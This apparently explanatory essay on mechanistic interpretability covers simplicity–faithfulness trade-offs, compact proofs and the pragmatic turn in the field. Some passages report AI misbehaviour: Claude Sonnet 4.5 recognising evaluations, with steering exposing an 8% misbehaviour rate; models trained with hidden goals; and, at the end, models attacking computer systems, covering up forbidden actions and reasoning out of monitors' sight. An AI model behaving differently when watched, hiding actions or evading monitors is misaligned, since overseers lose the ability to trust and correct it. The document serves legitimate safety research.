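Barez and colleagues recommend combining such analysis with tests of the model's behaviour and stating exactly what the analysis covered. For example, a team could write that it found no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that the model has none. The team should also name the prompts it used, because a circuit that was inactive on all of them would have had no score to rank.

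## How much simplification do interpretability researchers accept?

Anyone who draws a readable diagram of a large network has to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Researchers usually set a cut-off, such as keeping the parts that account for 80% of the influence on an answer. They disagree about how strict the cut-off should be, and some doubt that a very large model has any explanation that is both true and short enough to read.

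### A price for each mistake

The trade-off can be written as a score, where the best explanation has the lowest one:

score = description length + w × mismatch

Description length is the number of bits needed to state the explanation. Mismatch measures how far the explanation departs from the network. The researcher chooses the weight w, the number of extra bits they will accept to remove one unit of mismatch.

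By one count, a diagram of GPT-2 small could contain 32,491 arrows, or edges, and specifying one of them takes about 15 bits. Suppose a circuit with 10 edges falls short of the network's behaviour by 30 percentage points, and one with 200 edges falls short by 5.

| Circuit | Description length | Mismatch | Score if w = 10 | Score if w = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 edges | 150 bits | 30 | 450 | 6,150 |
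| 200 edges | 3,000 bits | 5 | 3,050 | 4,000 |

The small circuit scores better when the weight w is 10, and the large one scores better when w is 200. They tie at w = 114, where removing one percentage point of mismatch offsets between seven and eight extra arrows. A teacher might reasonably choose a low weight, and someone who wants to disable a dangerous behaviour might choose a high one.

The choice is less arbitrary if mismatch is also measured in bits. Someone could send the circuit, followed by a correction for each prompt on which its predictions differ from the network's. Mismatch is then the average correction length per prompt, and w is the number of prompts. If that average is 0.5 bits for the small circuit and 0.1 for the large one, the large circuit gives the shorter total message beyond 7,125 prompts. Statisticians call this approach minimum description length.

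However, the shortest description of a network may not help anyone understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a zip file compresses a document but isn't obviously easier to understand. They regard an explanation as the kind of compression that helps people understand.

Researchers can also set the largest acceptable mismatch in advance and look for the smallest circuit that stays within it. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) allows a circuit's accuracy to be at most five percentage points below the full network's. Researchers still have to choose this limit, though they no longer have to choose a weight.

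### Fewer boxes, more bits

Researchers have no agreed way to measure simplicity, and reasonable measures can disagree. Suppose diagram A shows 10 learned features from a dictionary of 30 million, and diagram B shows 12 of GPT-2 small's 156 attention heads and MLP blocks. Identifying each feature takes about 25 bits, and identifying each head or block takes about 7. Both diagrams also need one bit for each pair of boxes to specify whether an arrow joins them. Diagram A therefore has fewer boxes but takes more bits to describe.

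| Diagram | Boxes | Arrows | Bits for the boxes | Bits for the arrows | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 248 | 45 | 293 |
| B | 12 | 60 | 87 | 66 | 153 |

Diagram A has fewer boxes and a third as many arrows, but it takes nearly twice as many bits to specify. Most readers would prefer A if its boxes were labeled "Texas" and "capital" while some of B's boxes each stood for a block of 3,072 neurons. The bit count measures how hard a part is to specify, which has little to do with how hard it is to understand.

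Even the number of possible arrows depends on a convention. The figure of 32,491 for GPT-2 small includes separate arrows into the query, key and value inputs of every attention head. Senthil Kumar draws a single arrow into each layer's attention as a whole, which gives the same network 2,041 possible arrows.

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested whether a model with simpler features also has a smaller circuit. Elimadi trained two copies of GPT-2 small on the same billion tokens, one normally and one adversarially. In adversarial training, an automatic search repeatedly shifts the word vectors slightly in whatever direction most hurts the model's predictions, and the model learns to predict well despite the shifts. After training, both copies still chose the right name over 99% of the time in sentences like the one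 about Mary and John.

Elimadi then trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of each copy. At the words that matter for the task, 1,196 features were active in the adversarially trained model, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the ordinary one. The autoencoder also reconstructed that model's activations slightly more accurately. By these measures the adversarially trained model is simpler, but the number of edges in its circuit depends on how faithful the circuit has to be:

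| Faithfulness required | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarially trained model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi tried only certain circuit sizes, so the ties are approximate. Someone who accepts 85% would conclude that the two models are about equally simple, but someone who wants 95% would find one eight times simpler. At 70% the ordinary model has the smaller circuit, although Elimadi doesn't consider a circuit faithful below 85%.

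The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other adversarially trained models and in a pair trained on different text. But the study covers one small model, and only one task on which the two copies performed equally well. The features also came from only one of the twelve layers the circuit runs through, which may partly explain why the two measures disagree. For anyone hoping to draw the circuit, the most discouraging result is probably the 16,000 edges, about half of all the edges in the ordinary model.

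### Understanding as a short proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) turns explanations of small transformers into proofs that the transformers reach at least a certain accuracy. The transformers had learned to find the largest number in a list. A proof is compact if checking it takes little computation, so this measure doesn't depend on counting boxes in a diagram.

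Suppose a network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and has to pick the larger. The simplest way to prove how accurate it is is to run it on all 10,000 pairs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network.

Now suppose someone discovers that the network gives each number a score equal to the number itself and picks the number with the higher score. Other weights, which nobody understands, can shift each score by up to 0.6, so they can change the difference between two scores by at most 1.2. That is too little to reverse the order of numbers that differ by 2 or more, but it might reverse the order of numbers that differ by 1. There are 198 such pairs, so this proof guarantees an accuracy of only 98.02%, but it requires checking just 100 scores and one limit on the shifts.

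Further research might show that the shifts never exceed 0.4. The short proof would then guarantee 100%, because two shifts of 0.4 can't close a gap of 1. This better explanation would improve the guarantee without lengthening the proof.

Gross and colleagues tried many kinds of proof on 151 transformers and found that shorter proofs gave looser guarantees. They estimated how much understanding a proof used by counting the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the proof was right about the model's structure. Proofs that used less understanding tended to be longer. The parts the researchers couldn't shorten seemed to involve components they didn't understand.

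With this method, a wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the program that computes the guarantee works from the network's real weights. A mistaken explanation instead leads to a weaker guarantee or a longer proof. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the tightness of the guarantee as the explanation's accuracy and the compactness of the proof as its simplicity.

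The method's main weakness is that a proof has to allow for the worst case. Thousands of tiny unexplained contributions usually cancel almost completely, but unless their signs are known, the proof has to treat them as if they all had the same sign. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of such errors as a major obstacle. In a large model, it could easily make the guarantee worthless. The method also needs a precise definition of the right answer, which exists for finding the largest number in a list but not for giving honest advice.

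### Changing the network to suit the diagram

Researchers can train a network that is easier to draw instead of searching for a simple account of an existing one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the matching quotation mark, they found circuits small enough to trace connection by connection.

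Making the weights sparser made the models worse at predicting text. Larger models balanced sparsity and capability better, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it sees no sign of such techniques becoming efficient enough for the most advanced models.

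Senthil Kumar's method needs less computation because it modifies an existing model for one behaviour at a time. It ranks the model's edges by their estimated effect on the behaviour and cuts the weakest 30%. A small trainable add-on then learns to reproduce the original model's output probabilities using only the remaining edges. The method keeps the cut if the model's accuracy on the task and its predictions of ordinary text stay within set limits. Otherwise it restores the edges and tries a smaller cut.

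Senthil Kumar tested this on four behaviours in eight models. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the circuit was smaller than the best one an established search method found in the unmodified model, and on average about eight times smaller. The same cuts without the add-on gave larger circuits in 29 combinations, so most of the benefit comes from changing the model.

If a circuit is small enough, researchers can test every subset of its edges to see whether a smaller circuit would be enough. A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, which a computer can test in full. A circuit with 400 edges has 2⁴⁰⁰, which is too many. Senthil Kumar ran the full test on 19 small circuits and found removable edges in eight of them. The other eleven contained nothing unnecessary. Wang and colleagues could only sample the subsets of their 26 attention heads.

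The diagram may now describe the modified model rather than the original, because the add-on learns to match the original's outputs but not necessarily its steps. Some evidence eases this concern. For the task of choosing a name, the method kept 24 heads, 17 of which already had a documented role. An equally accurate circuit from the unmodified model needed 61 heads, 36 of which had no documented role. In 10 of 11 comparisons, the condensed circuits also predicted the unmodified models' mistakes better than circuits of the same size taken from those models.

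Senthil Kumar describes the circuit for choosing a name as a sufficient part of the published mechanism rather than a reconstruction of it. Someone who used it to disable the behaviour in the original model might miss a backup mechanism that the circuit leaves out. Using the modified model in place of the original would avoid this problem, but condensing a single behaviour leaves the rest of the model as hard to read as before. Because each MLP block counts as a single node, a circuit with 13 edges may still contain thousands of neurons.

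### Does a huge model have a short explanation?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that an advanced model probably can't be reduced to an explanation that a person can keep in mind. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they note that the model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If this billionfold compression were possible, they say, engineers could probably have made the model itself much smaller.

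Hendrycks and Hiscott expect a simplified summary of a model to leave out the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer. They consider this especially bad for safety, because risks often arise in unusual situations. A rule that correctly describes 99.9% of a model's responses to a billion requests is still wrong about a million of them.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, does one task. The researchers found a group of components that seemed responsible for the model's performance, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems without tracking every molecule.

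The argument from size is strong against a one-paragraph account of everything a model does, but researchers rarely attempt one. "Find the state, then name its capital" can accurately describe a model's method even though the list of capitals the model has memorised is much longer. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that this short account leaves out exceptions, since it doesn't show which capitals the model gets wrong. But a large model can combine short methods with a great deal of stored information.

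Geoffrey Hinton said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify pedestrians in images, someone would have solved the problem long ago. But a rule can be simple and still hard to find. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites a small transformer that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. Researchers recognised its method, which was based on waves, only after studying the trained network.

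Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* replies that biologists have learned a lot about complex systems by describing them at several levels, and that researchers have much better access to an artificial network than biologists have to a cell. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this being true, but the point about access is correct. Better access doesn't settle the argument, though, because people lack a short description of the network, and even perfect access doesn't guarantee that one exists.

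Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a more theoretical reason for hope. A pendulum's positions over an hour would fill a long table, but an equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce them. Networks that do well on new data must likewise have learned regularities, so there should be something in them to compress. They think researchers should look for this structure inside the network and require explanations to be mechanistically as well as behaviourally faithful. They also conjecture that people can understand the algorithms such networks learn, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and say the whole project is intractable without it.

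The regularities are evidence that a network contains something to explain, but they don't show that the explanation is short. A terabyte compressed a thousandfold is still a gigabyte, enough to hold the text of more than a thousand novels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that some networks may memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty shortcuts.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose judging explanations by several virtues that philosophers of science have identified, including accuracy, simplicity and the power to unify different phenomena. An account of induction heads does well on unification, because it explains how a model repeats both a surname in a story and a variable name in a program. Using several virtues is more informative than using a single score, but two virtues can conflict, and someone then has to decide which matters more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi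 list a clear definition of simplicity among the things the field still needs.

### Judging an explanation by what people can do with it

Nanda's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now judges its work by results on "proxy tasks" that researchers can test on current models and that resemble problems they expect with future ones. In the formula, the team has replaced mismatch with failure at a task.

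Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0% in Anthropic's tests, but it had often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers recorded its activations on a prompt about being tested and on a contrasting prompt about a real user, then took the difference as a direction in activation space. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had no circuit diagram, only a direction computed from two prompts, which is a very simple explanation.

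The team's work on sparse autoencoders supported the same conclusion. In early 2024 the team kept reducing the autoencoders' reconstruction error without knowing how small it had to be for them to be useful. The team learned more by trying them on tasks. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that they are good for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

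Researchers who take this approach accept a lot of missing detail. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, summed up the hope as picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time and relying on other methods to fill the gaps. That may be enough for a monitor that is one safeguard among several, but it is not enough to show that a model has no hidden plan.

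Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote that the returns from interpretability were "roughly nonexistent". The Sonnet result is a counterexample, but it also supports the kind of method they recommend, because that kind of method produced it. One long-time sceptic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, thanked Nanda and said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. But a single direction is a drastic simplification too, so the objection about rare cases also applies to it.

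Some critics think the pragmatic approach to interpretability will make it harder to learn how networks work. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh distinguishes understanding a model from improving a metric, and expects projects that only improve understanding to lose support. Yogesh's example is a method Anthropic published in May 2026 that trains a model to translate activations into ordinary text. The text may be useful, but it can describe thoughts that aren't in the activations, and nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which words.

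Another commenter on the post objected that scientists can rarely predict what a discovery will be good for, citing Newton and Darwin. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* agrees with the overall approach but asks how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped resembling the real problem.

A proxy task can itself test understanding, which is the best answer to the worry about understanding. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to discover it. Google DeepMind also counts predicting the result of an intervention as a suitable task, and it allows research driven by curiosity, with a check after about two weeks. That schedule is a poor fit for a project that needs ten years before it can predict anything. It is harder to know whether a proxy task is misleading. Google DeepMind recommends regularly looking for ways in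 which a task could mislead, but that depends on someone thinking of the right one.

In the Sonnet experiment, pushing the model's activations along a direction might have revealed misbehaviour that the model had been hiding during tests, or it might have caused new misbehaviour. The 8% result would look the same either way. Google DeepMind acknowledges that telling these apart is a core difficulty. An account of how the direction affects the model's decisions would help.

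### The case for reverse engineering

Sharkey and colleagues describe the more ambitious programme in three steps. Researchers divide a network into parts, work out what each part does, and test whether they were right. If the test fails, they change the division or the descriptions and try again.

They argue this is necessary because networks often solve problems in ways people wouldn't think of. Image classifiers may recognise an elephant by the texture of its skin rather than its shape, or a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it. Someone who searched the fish classifier for "fins" and "scales" might find both and still miss that it was relying on fingers. Nanda's comparison of methods supports this, since simple tools work best when researchers already know what to look for.

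Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as being able to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs would require nearly complete reverse engineering, with almost no mismatch between the explanation and the network, but the other goals may require much less. The paper collects the views of 29 researchers, including Nanda and Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, so the definition had to suit people with different ambitions.

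Google DeepMind gives several reasons to think complete reverse engineering is still far off. The errors of sparse autoencoders show no sign of disappearing. Networks compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Models also now work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so researchers have more to explain than a single prediction. The team doesn't rule out success, and considers the programme one of several reasonable approaches worth trying.

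The best argument for betting on a nearly complete account is that some conclusions, such as that a model has no circuit for deception, require one. Some people have also become more hopeful because of recent work, including adversarial parameter decomposition, which divides up a network's weights, and Cammarata's finding that most neurons in a modern model have one main function.

In 2025 most of the effort still went into reverse engineering. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimated that it occupied the equivalent of 100–200 full-time researchers, while *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated 30–60 for pragmatic interpretability. The two groups overlap, and the list for pragmatic interpretability includes Sharkey.

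Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed the attribution graphs behind the Dallas drawing, has since moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) says the team's main aim had historically been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it says, the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at different levels of abstraction.

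Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency than with the limits of diagrams. People have monitored models partly by reading their written reasoning, but newer models can solve more problems without writing any. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. A partial account can explain a particular action if it includes what led to that action.
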